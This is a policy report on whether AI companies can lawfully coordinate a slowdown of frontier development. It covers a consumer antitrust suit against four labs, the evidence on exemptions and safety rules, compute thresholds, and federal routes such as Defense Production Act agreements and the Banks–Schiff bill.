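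AI companies could leave the punishment out of their agreement, but each would then have the incentive to cheat shown in the payoff table in the section on Anthropic's request. In that example, a penalty above 1 was enough to keep both companies from racing. A private contract might not secure that penalty, because American courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that violate antitrust law. A lab that broke its promise could argue that the promise was illegal and pay nothing. The contract would also be strong evidence against the companies.

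AI companies could try a vaguer arrangement, in which executives praise restraint in public and watch what their rivals do. This would be harder to challenge in court, but it would do little to reassure a lab that suspected another of secretly training a larger model. Verification matters most when companies distrust each other, and they would find it hard to arrange without talking to each other.

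### Buist v. Anthropic

*Buist v. Anthropic*, the lawsuit that consumers filed on 18 September, concerns such public statements. It is before the federal court for the Northern District of California. The four plaintiffs live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to the summary of Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country.

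*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the complaint's single claim, that the companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Within about an hour of its publication, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward.

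Stan reports that the complaint's only factual sources are named executives' public statements and press reports. These facts are hard to deny, but their meaning is open to dispute. "Dario is right" could be a commitment or an opinion. Nobody specified how much to slow down, or for how long. The first step of the plan, which Altman accepted, was to admit outside evaluators, and a company can do that without slowing down.

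The allegations about private contact may matter more. The plaintiffs claim that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July, and they cite Chris Lehane's statement that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and learn what those meetings were about. Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against it seems to rest largely on Musk's post.

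The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement shows that the employees saw a reason to coordinate, but according to the Associated Press, they asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Antitrust law generally protects lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition.

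#### The waiver request as evidence

The complaint uses Amodei's request for a waiver against him. It notes that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to slow down. It argues that by asking whether coordination was lawful, the companies showed that they understood it as coordination. It treats Altman's statement two days later that OpenAI would not wait as evidence that they intended to go ahead regardless.

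The inference is weak in Amodei's case. People who have already formed a cartel seldom ask the government for permission to form one, and his request suggests he thought the riskiest conversations had not happened yet. Altman's statement is more awkward for the companies, but he was talking about starting work that would give the public confidence in AI safety, and much of that work would be lawful.

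The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for an exemption or for regulation, and that each company may slow down on its own, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to companies agreeing on restraint together, which they call a "shortcut". If courts treated a request for permission as evidence of guilt, careful companies would stop asking, and regulators would learn of their plans later or not at all.

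#### The alleged harm

Antitrust plaintiffs usually complain about a price increase, but here the price stayed the same, and the plaintiffs allege that the product became worse than it would have been under competition. If a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service that would have been worth $22 without the agreement, she has lost $2 a month. In their complaint, the plaintiffs call this loss a "quality-adjusted overcharge".

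Proving the harm will be difficult. The plaintiffs would have to estimate how good ChatGPT would have been without the alleged agreement, and how much subscribers would have valued the difference. They concede in their complaint that the effect had not yet reached the products when they sued, since the alleged agreement was only days old and models take months to develop. This matters less for the injunction they want, because an injunction can prevent future losses.

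None of the four companies immediately commented on the lawsuit. Levine reported that by 3 October the plaintiffs had served all of them, but none had filed a response. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later, though courts often extend such deadlines. No news outlet appears to have reported on any responses since. The judge has not certified a class, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December 2026.

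The companies will probably ask the court to dismiss the case under *Twombly*. The plaintiffs' allegations are stronger than the telephone customers' were, since the executives were replying to a specific proposal for joint action. But the plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge that the replies were plausibly a commitment to slow down, and so far they have identified no model that any company delayed as a result.

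### What losing would cost

A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit receives three times its losses, an award known as treble damages. Congress chose this multiple partly because many violations go undetected, so collusion would still be profitable on average if violators who were caught repaid only the losses. The same multiple would apply in *Buist*, even though the defendants are accused of colluding in public.

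If an illegal slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month for a year, their losses would be $240 million. The companies would owe triple that, $720 million, plus the plaintiffs' legal fees.

Each company could be liable for the whole amount, not just its own customers' share, and it could not force the others to contribute. If one defendant settled for $20 million, the court would subtract that sum after trebling, so the remaining defendants would still owe $700 million. This puts pressure on each company to settle before the others do. Even a startup with a few thousand subscribers that joined a pause for good reasons could be liable for the losses of everyone who pays for ChatGPT.

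Felstead thinks these risks would discourage even a pause that might survive in court. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, further class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue even when federal officials do not. The amount owed would also grow with the length of the slowdown. If the slowdown in this example lasted three years, subscribers would lose $720 million and the companies would owe $2.16 billion.

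## Do safety rules and exemptions protect established companies?

In his quoted remarks, Ferguson offered no evidence that regulation and antitrust exemptions protect established companies. Economists have measured the effects of both in other industries, though seldom together. The evidence that exemptions protect established companies is stronger than the evidence that safety rules do. The effect of an AI safety rule depends a good deal on how large a company must be before the rule applies.

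### Europe's privacy law

Some of the most detailed evidence on regulation concerns privacy. In May 2018 the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits companies' use of personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines the GDPR's effect on vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics.

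Throughout 2018, the researchers visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using software that made them look like a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after enforcement began, the average site used 15% fewer vendors. Sites were more likely to keep their largest vendors, so concentration, a measure of how far a few large companies dominate a market, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook drove the increase.

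By the end of the year, the market as a whole had returned to where it started, but sites still used 6% fewer advertising vendors, the kind regulators scrutinised most, than before the law. That part of the market was also 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues put more weight on their one-week figures, because sites had been adding vendors for years and that growth could hide a lasting loss. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have stopped worrying about fines.

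Small vendors probably lost business here because their customers saw a big vendor as the safer legal choice. This differs from the usual argument about barriers to entry, which is that small companies struggle to pay for compliance. The study did not cover prices or count new companies. It cites other research in which venture capital investment in EU technology companies was lower after the law, which comes closer to measuring entry.

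The finding only partly applies to AI. Under the GDPR, a website could be fined over the data it shared with its vendors, whereas the main AI proposals put the duties on developers. A bank that bought a startup's model would not violate the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that OpenAI supports, if the startup neglected its duties. The GDPR also applies to small companies, which the FRONTIER Act mostly exempts. But cautious customers could still favour incumbents, because if only large developers have to hire an auditor, smaller ones may have no audit to show them.

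### Can a safety rule help newcomers?

The GDPR benefited privacy compliance vendors as well as Google and Facebook. Websites more than doubled their use of these vendors. AI testing rules would probably create similar work for independent evaluators, but evaluators do not compete with the companies they test, so their success would not threaten established AI companies.

Generic drugs are a better example. An American company cannot sell a copy of a prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. In 1984 Congress made approval much cheaper by letting companies show that a copy delivers the same ingredient to the body in the same way, instead of repeating the original clinical trials. Generics filled about 19% of American prescriptions that year and now fill about 90%. Insurers and pharmacists had other reasons to prefer cheap drugs, but few patients would take a pill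 from a company they had never heard of if no regulator had checked it.

An AI test could do the same for a startup that a bank has never heard of. The test would have to be inexpensive, and small developers would need the right to take it voluntarily. However, generic companies mostly copy old medicines, and AI has no equivalent of the original drug to compare a new model with. The generic drug example shows that a safety rule can help newcomers compete for existing customers, but it is less informative about whether they could overtake the leaders.

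### The record of exemptions

Congress created the 12-member Antitrust Modernization Commission to review antitrust law. The commission's 2007 *Report and Recommendations* advised Congress to grant exemptions rarely, and only for conduct that would otherwise risk liability and that served a specific goal more important than competition. Companies that wanted an exemption would have to prove their case. FTC staff had expressed a similar preference for competition in *Statutory Immunities and Exemptions*, Abbott's (2005) testimony to the commission, so Ferguson's distrust of exemptions was not new at his agency.

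The commission held hearings on three of the more than thirty exemptions then in force, covering insurance, ocean shipping and exports, and found no compelling justification for any of them. Shipping companies had long been allowed to fix rates together. They argued that they still needed protection for useful cooperation, such as sharing equipment at crowded ports, because even a small risk of a lawsuit would deter them. The commission replied that hundreds of thousands of businesses manage that risk every day. It quoted a survey of the industry that found rates had fallen most steeply as the rate-fixing groups lost power.

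The commission rejected legal certainty as a reason for any exemption and required that the conduct risk liability. Amodei's narrower waiver is harder to justify by this test than an exemption for a coordinated slowdown, because some of the conversations it would cover may already be lawful. A slowdown would meet the liability requirement more easily, but it would also do more harm to competition and customers.

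These findings have limits. The commission did not study most exemptions in depth, and one of its members, Garza, thought nobody had shown that the export exemption harmed competition. None of the three exemptions was meant to prevent a catastrophe.

The commission also cited a trucking study that comes unusually close to Ferguson's combination, because it estimated the effects of regulation and antitrust immunity separately. The study covered shipments too small to fill a truck in states that still regulated trucking. Limits on entry raised rates by more than 20%, rate regulation by 5%, and antitrust immunity for certain conduct by about 12%.

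This evidence supports both halves of Ferguson's claim, but the entry limits were economic regulation rather than safety rules. States that regulated trucking this way typically made a new trucker show that the public needed its service, however safe its trucks were. No current AI proposal would require a developer to show that the public needs a new AI product. The figure for antitrust immunity probably applies better to AI, since an agreement to compete less works in much the same way in any industry. The commission's reported figures do not show whether each restriction made the other more harmful, which is the part of Ferguson's argument illustrated by the worked example about a newcomer.

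#### Insurance

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts "the business of insurance" from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, except for boycotts, coercion and intimidation. (The Ferguson in its name was a senator from Michigan.) Insurers defended the exemption mainly because it let them share records of past claims. An insurer with 2,000 customers sees too few house fires to estimate how often they happen, so it needs other companies' records to set a sensible price.

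An exemption can therefore help small companies, at least if it covers information sharing. The commission thought courts would allow such sharing even without an exemption. Four of its members specifically called for repealing the exemption, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007), while one insurers' group said the commission did not fully understand how it worked.

Congress ended most of the antitrust exemption for health insurers in a law signed on 13 January 2021 (Crowell & Moring, *New Legislation Eliminates Long-Standing Antitrust Immunity for Health Insurers*, 2021). The insurers' trade association objected, but the House passed the bill by voice vote and the Senate passed it unanimously. The Justice Department welcomed the law, saying courts had sometimes read the exemption to allow "a range of harmful anticompetitive conduct". A statement in the Congressional Record (2020) warned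 that smaller insurers could suffer.

The new law still protects sharing historical loss data, actuarial work that does not restrain trade, and standard policy forms, according to a client alert from the law firm King & Spalding. Congress kept roughly the part that small insurers had the best reason to want. An AI exemption limited to reports of dangerous flaws would resemble these remaining protections. But health insurers had the broad exemption for about 75 years, and other insurers still have it, which suggests that Congress finds it easier to grant an exemption than to take one back.

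### The carmakers and the smog

The carmakers' case began as a joint effort to reduce smog. Researchers had established in the early 1950s that cars were a major cause of it, and in 1955 the American carmakers agreed to share technical data and license their pollution-control patents to one another. The federal government encouraged such joint work, according to Time.

The agreement also stopped any carmaker from announcing a new pollution device, or offering it for public use, until the others consented, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. A carmaker that solved the problem first therefore could not use its solution to win customers.

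In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged a sixteen-year conspiracy, according to the history website Pop History Dig. One device at issue was a simple connection that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. General Motors had developed it, and it cost the buyer $5 to $10. The companies fitted it to all their cars starting with the 1963 models. The department alleged that they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait.

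The government also accused executives of lying when they said it would be "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. The companies did install the controls, but the government said they did so only because firms outside the car industry had developed similar devices.

The carmakers denied all the charges, and a grand jury had already investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want. People now similarly warn that antitrust law deters AI safety work.

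The same court explained in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) that the carmakers settled in October 1969, after eight months of negotiation, without admitting liability. The settlement barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls. States and cities objected because they wanted a trial or an admission that would help them win triple damages of their own. The judge approved the settlement anyway, and the Supreme Court affirmed in March 1970.

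More than twenty states sued separately. By 1973 an appeals court had rejected their claims for damages, but they still wanted the carmakers to pay for fitting pollution controls to older cars. The trial judge assumed that the companies had agreed to delay but dismissed the cases. He reasoned that antitrust law protects competition, while the states were complaining about dirty air, and he thought they were trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form". The states lost because antitrust law could not remedy harm to public health, whereas the engineers' society lost in the Supreme Court because public safety could not excuse a restraint on competition.

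In August 1981 the Justice Department and the carmakers agreed to relax the restrictions, but the court cancelled that deal in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1981) because the department had skipped the required public explanation and comment. A *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) then allowed lawful joint research and any agreement that the department approved in writing. It still banned agreements to delay installing pollution controls and was due to expire after five years.

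AI companies have a much stronger case than the carmakers, because they would be delaying the dangerous product itself, whereas the carmakers allegedly delayed a safety device. But an exemption for "safety cooperation" in 1955 might well have protected the carmakers' agreement, including the rule that no company could adopt the device before the others. AI companies could likewise agree that none would adopt an expensive safeguard until all of them did. A careful exemption would therefore let each company do more for safety than the agreement required.

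The case also supports Ferguson's concern about newcomers. If the government was right about the 1966 models, firms outside the agreement forced the carmakers to act. A rule that kept such firms out would have prolonged the delay.

### Whom would the AI rules bind?

Most AI safety rules apply only above a certain amount of computing power, measured by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. David Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Some rules also set a minimum for revenue or spending.

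| Rule | Threshold | When a newcomer would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft, as Sacks described it | 10²⁵ operations | Long before it was a rival |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | 10²⁶ operations | Before it was a rival |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | As it became a rival |
| California's SB 53, large developer | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Probably after |
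| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years | After |

The computing thresholds can be converted into rough training costs. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice and costs $3 an hour to rent. Training with 10²⁵ operations would cost about $8 million, 10²⁶ about $83 million, and 10²⁷ about $830 million. A well-funded startup could cross the lowest threshold with a model that used a hundredth of the computing used to train the leading models.

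Sacks was therefore right to object to 10²⁵ as a definition of the frontier. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed threshold catches more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, the $83 million run would cost about $21 million after four years. But Sacks also wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, so he objected partly to where Anthropic had set the threshold.

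The FRONTIER Act deals with this better. Officials could raise its thresholds but never lower them, and would have to review them at least every two years, according to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives. A developer that had just become "large" would get at least 90 days to publish its safety framework and hire an auditor. A smaller frontier developer would mainly have to report on the models it releases. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill focused on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

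At the hypothetical price of $5 million each, three annual audits would cost $15 million. The smallest developer that needed them would have spent at least $1 billion on AI in the same period, so the audits would add at most 1.5% to its spending. That would hardly stop a company that could otherwise afford to compete. The bill's most demanding requirement, continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, would apply only after a company had taken in more than $5 billion.

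The text of California's law that Counsel Stack reproduces defines a large frontier developer by its revenue in the previous calendar year. A newcomer could therefore train a model as powerful as the leaders' and count as large only after it had earned enough revenue. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic had helped to pass this law, which somewhat supports his claim that the company favours rules that spare smaller rivals. Anthropic's own draft is evidence against that claim if its computing threshold worked as Sacks described.

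A threshold set to benefit newcomers can also miss dangerous models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warned that a broad definition would burden relatively harmless models, but a narrow one could miss a developer that achieved the same abilities with less computing. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a model built on one that had taken only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the usual estimate, which is below every threshold in the table. Such a company could become a serious competitor without being subject to the rules, which is good for competition but possibly bad for safety.

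### Competitors outside an agreement

Even if all four companies in the consumers' lawsuit did agree to slow down, Meta, smaller developers such as Cohere, and every developer in China would be free to carry on, and customers could switch to whichever improved fastest.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba matter particularly because they publish open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model. An American business can therefore rent computers and sell access to a Chinese model even if the developer has no American office. If ChatGPT stopped improving, a free model that was nearly as good would become an increasingly attractive alternative.

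How quickly these outsiders could end a slowdown depends on how far behind they are and how much the leaders slow. Suppose they trail by six months and the leaders cut their pace in half. The gap would shrink by half a month each month and close after a year. If the leaders slowed by only a tenth, it would take five years. Outside competition would thus end a severe slowdown quickly, but a mild one could last long enough to cost subscribers a lot of money.

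Even these figures probably overstate the pressure. Followers learn from the leaders' published work and sometimes train on the outputs of the leaders' models, so if the leaders slowed down, the followers could slow down too. Many banks and government agencies would also hesitate to use a Chinese model, even on American computers, because they fear hidden flaws.

In November Amodei said the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That may be an excellent reason for the controls, but they also hold back some of the rivals most likely to undermine a slowdown among American companies, and could be a bigger barrier for those rivals than any audit.

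Safety rules could have a similar effect. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer covers companies in foreign commerce, so it could apply to a Chinese company that released a large enough model in the United States. American officials would struggle to inspect that company or to recall weights that people had already downloaded. If they responded by stopping American businesses from hosting such models, incumbents would lose important competitors, even if the restriction also improved security.

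### How much of the claim holds up

The evidence best supports Ferguson's warning when an exemption lets companies limit what they sell or how fast they improve it. The trucking estimate and the shipping record both support the warning, and the carmakers' case shows how a joint effort with a good purpose can let companies hold each other back. The evidence gives much less reason to fear an exemption that covers only warnings about dangerous flaws, since even when Congress repealed health insurers' exemption, it let them keep sharing some information.

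Ferguson's claim about regulation is too broad. Safety rules can strengthen established companies, as the GDPR did at least briefly, but a rule that starts at $1 billion of spending is unlikely to keep out startups. He would have more reason to suspect a rule that started at 10²⁵ operations, regardless of revenue or spending.

Whether safety rules and an antitrust exemption would do more harm together than separately is still a mostly theoretical question. The combination would be most dangerous if the exemption covered agreements on the pace of AI development and the rules also shut out Meta's open models or the Chinese ones. An official acting on Ferguson's warning could start by asking which of these competitors could still sell to Americans.

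## Who could grant an exemption, and what has Washington done?

Only Congress can give AI companies the broad exemption that worried Ferguson, and it has not done so. But a 1950 law lets the president approve some agreements among competitors. A bill introduced in July 2026 would let AI developers agree to slow down after notifying the Justice Department. The White House has obtained voluntary safety commitments, which give the companies no protection from antitrust law.

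### Who holds the power

Congress wrote the federal antitrust laws and can exempt conduct from them by passing another law. It can also override state antitrust law, so a single statute can protect a company from every kind of plaintiff. The Justice Department and the FTC can only decline to sue. Law360 reported in October that AI companies had approached federal regulators as well as Congress about a broad exemption, which only Congress could grant.

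If both agencies decline to sue, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general still can. The agencies can also reverse that decision later. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring criminal charges, so an administration that took office in January 2029 could prosecute companies for an agreement they made in December 2026 with this administration's approval.

The president cannot waive antitrust law informally either. In the 1930s, major oil companies jointly bought surplus gasoline to keep its price up. When the Justice Department prosecuted them, they argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and encouraged them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that even if officials had known about the purchases and "winked at them or tacitly approved them," the companies gained no immunity. Congress had created a procedure for obtaining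 immunity, and the companies had not used it.

A state can sometimes protect companies from federal antitrust law. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed a California programme that restricted how many raisins growers could sell, because the state itself had imposed the restriction. Under later decisions, a state must say clearly that it intends to replace competition, and it must actively supervise the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based in California, so a California agency that set a pace for AI development might be able to protect them. The White House, which has supported a moratorium on state AI laws, would probably oppose such a plan.

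### Agreements for national defence

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Section 708 of the act lets competitors make "voluntary agreements" that help provide for the national defence, a term that now includes protecting critical infrastructure such as the power grid. The procedure has five main steps:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or to preparations for it.
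2. An official who is acting for the president consults the attorney general and the FTC chairman, and gets the attorney general's approval before talking to companies.
3. Companies and officials draft the agreement at meetings that the government announces at least a week ahead. An official chairs each meeting, the Justice Department and the FTC send representatives, and somebody keeps a full transcript.
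4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
5. The agreement takes effect for up to five years, after which officials can renew it. The attorney general and the FTC chairman monitor it in the meantime.

Companies that follow the procedure and keep to the agreement have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases under state and federal law. They must prove that their conduct fell within the agreement, and they lose the defence if their purpose was to violate antitrust law.

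During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 for an agreement that let makers and distributors of medical supplies share information about shortages and coordinate where supplies went. The agency held a public meeting about the agreement in May 2020, and the agreement took effect that August. Three months is fast for government, but some AI labs would release a new model in that time.

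A president who wanted a slowdown could try the same route without waiting for Congress. He could argue that an AI capable of disabling the power grid threatens the national defence. The procedure would also provide the government mediation that Amodei said would help, and customers and smaller developers would learn of the talks from the published notices.

Officials have mostly used section 708 to obtain more of something, such as masks or space on cargo ships, and its heading refers to the "expansion of production capacity and supply". A slowdown would reduce supply, which makes it harder to justify legally. A court might still accept one, because the president can approve agreements that help provide for the national defence, whether or not they increase production, but companies relying on this argument would be taking a risk.

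The attorney general would have to consult Ferguson about such an agreement but could approve it over his objection. The more immediate obstacle is the president, whose administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging".

### Sharing information about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest existing model for a narrow AI exemption. Congress passed it after asking industry what protection companies needed to share information about threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025). It works roughly as follows:

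1. A company finds a sign of an attack, such as the address of a computer that is sending malicious software, or a way to block the attack.
2. It removes personal information that has nothing to do with the threat.
3. It passes the rest to other companies, including competitors, or helps them to respond.
4. If somebody sues over the exchange, the companies can point to the act, under which such sharing does not violate antitrust law as long as its purpose is cybersecurity.

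The act doesn't require anyone to approve or attend the exchange, relying instead on limits to what companies can share. It does not permit them to fix prices, divide up customers or organise a boycott, or to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning".

Because of the last limit, a law like this could not cover a slowdown. A lab can warn a rival about a security flaw without either of them delaying a model. But to agree on a delay, each lab would have to tell the other something about its plans, and the act leaves that kind of information unprotected.

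Congress gave the act an end date and has had trouble renewing it:

- 1 October 2025: the act expires because Congress has not renewed it, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities.
- 12 November 2025: Congress extends it to 30 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advises companies to prepare for another lapse.
- 3 February 2026: Congress renews it again, four days after it was due to expire, this time until 30 September, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*.
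- September 2026: a temporary funding bill moves the end date to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.

The act was therefore still in force on 5 December 2026, with six days left. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The delay has little to do with antitrust. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, says a long-term renewal must include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

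This history gives some reason to doubt that exemptions, once granted, last forever. If an exemption has an end date, Congress must act to extend it, and a single determined senator can delay even a popular extension. But a company may be reluctant to build a permanent system for sharing if it has to stop whenever Congress misses a deadline. An AI exemption with a short end date would have the same drawback, although a pause meant to last six months might not need a longer exemption.

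### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House the same day.

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese copying of AI models. Their summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), describes "distillation", in which a company sends a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

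That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. If OpenAI and Google could share information with Anthropic, they might spot a pattern that none could see alone. The summary argues that legal uncertainty discourages developers from doing this, since current law protects sharing information about cyber threats but not about AI threats. An article in Just Security similarly describes the bill as building on the 2015 precedent.

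The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes much further than that precedent. It would let companies exchange information and assistance about serious AI security risks, much as the 2015 act does for cyberattacks. A separate permission would let them "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit the development, training, release or use of AI to reduce those risks. The bill's sponsors promoted it as a way to catch Chinese copying, but it would also allow American developers to agree on a slowdown.

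It covers most of the risks that Amodei describes. It covers theft by China and other hostile countries, as well as AI that substantially helps someone build a biological weapon, disrupts critical infrastructure or escapes human control. It also covers AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes.

To use the second permission, companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing before they started, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so two labs could begin their slowdown the same day they sent the notice.

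If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. Under the bill's definition, other purposes can have played no more than an insubstantial part. That could be hard to prove, and a plaintiff would show a jury Amodei's line about pacing "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The exemption would also be a defence that companies could use only after they were sued. A judge usually can't dismiss a case because of such a defence unless the facts are already clear, so the companies might have to hand over internal documents and wait years for a decision. The bill would reduce the risk of losing a lawsuit like the one that consumers filed in September, but companies would still have to pay to defend themselves.

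#### What kind of slowdown would it allow?

A pause that begins when a model fails a test for biological weapons would fit the bill's terms well, because the companies could name the risk, the models they were holding back, and the conditions for ending the pause. A joint limit on using AI to build more capable AI might also fit, if the companies could show how it reduced one of the listed dangers. A general cap on the growth of AI capabilities would be harder to defend, because it would restrict many models that had not shown any specific danger.

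The bill gives the government little power to protect competition. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. The second ground could matter a great deal because the listed risks include dangerous AI development by China, and an attorney general could argue that an American slowdown would help China get ahead. But the bill would not let a court stop an agreement for harming customers or smaller rivals if the companies proved their purpose and the agreement reduced risk.

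The bill expressly excludes price fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts from its permission to share information, but does not repeat that exclusion for its permission to slow down. A plain agreement on prices would still be illegal, since it would not delay or limit AI. But if one lab agreed to stay out of cybersecurity models and another out of biology models, each citing the danger, the agreement would look a lot like dividing up a market, and the companies could at least argue that the bill allowed it.

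The public might never learn that a slowdown had begun. The Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notices secret and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Hiding the details of a dangerous flaw makes sense, but a startup would struggle to challenge an agreement it did not know about.

| | Defense Production Act, section 708 | 2015 cybersecurity act | Banks–Schiff bill |
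|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Agreements that help provide for the national defence | Sharing information about cyber threats | Sharing information about AI threats, and agreements to slow down |
| Who approves | A senior official and the attorney general | Nobody | Nobody, though a slowdown requires prior notice |
| Who supervises | The attorney general and the FTC chairman | Nobody in particular | The attorney general, who can go to court |
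| What the public learns | Notices of meetings and the attorney general's finding | Nothing, unless companies disclose it | Nothing, unless companies disclose it |
| When it ends | After five years, unless officials renew it | On 11 December 2026, unless Congress renews it | Never |

The bill therefore combines the wide reach of section 708 with supervision almost as light as the 2015 act's. Light supervision makes sense for sharing information, which rarely hurts customers, but it is harder to justify for an agreement to slow down. Congress could fix this by dropping the second permission, or by requiring approval, a public summary and an end date for any agreement that used it.

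#### How the bill changed

Two earlier versions were narrower. Latta's June version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), let companies exchange information to coordinate strategies for slowing down, but it did not clearly protect the slowdown itself. This was close to the permission for safety conversations that Amodei requested in September. The July bill replaced that wording with permission to make agreements.

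Latta's version also gave the FTC more power. Companies would have had to notify it as well as the attorney general. Either could have asked a court to stop them for "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", and the exemption would not have applied once either had determined that they were doing so. The bill that the four sponsors introduced five weeks later gives the FTC no role. Ferguson therefore had reason to dislike it, though he did not mention it in his quoted remarks at Georgetown.

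Other changes made the bill stricter. Under Latta's version, self-improving AI counted as a danger if it created a "reasonable" risk of one of the listed harms, but the July bill requires a "substantial" risk. It also leaves out harm to national economic security, which companies could have interpreted broadly.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

Congress passes a bill authorising military spending every year, so legislators often attach unrelated measures to it. Latta wrote his June text as an amendment to the House version. On 13 July, Schiff and Banks submitted a similar amendment in the Senate, numbered 6561 in the Congressional Record. It required notice only to the attorney general and, like Latta's, protected exchanges of information about a slowdown.

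The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means that senators could take it up later but had not debated it. According to an article reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), Democrats voted the next day against opening debate on the whole defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran, which were both unrelated to AI.

The narrow exemption Gold reported may have been based on the text Schiff and Banks submitted. That text was narrow in the dangers it covered and in what companies would have to prove, but it did extend to conversations about limiting AI development.

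By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Starks (2026) reported in November, in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, that business groups also want to use the defence bill to renew the 2015 cybersecurity act for ten years. If Congress cannot agree on that act's decade-old antitrust exemption, it is unlikely to add a more controversial one quickly.

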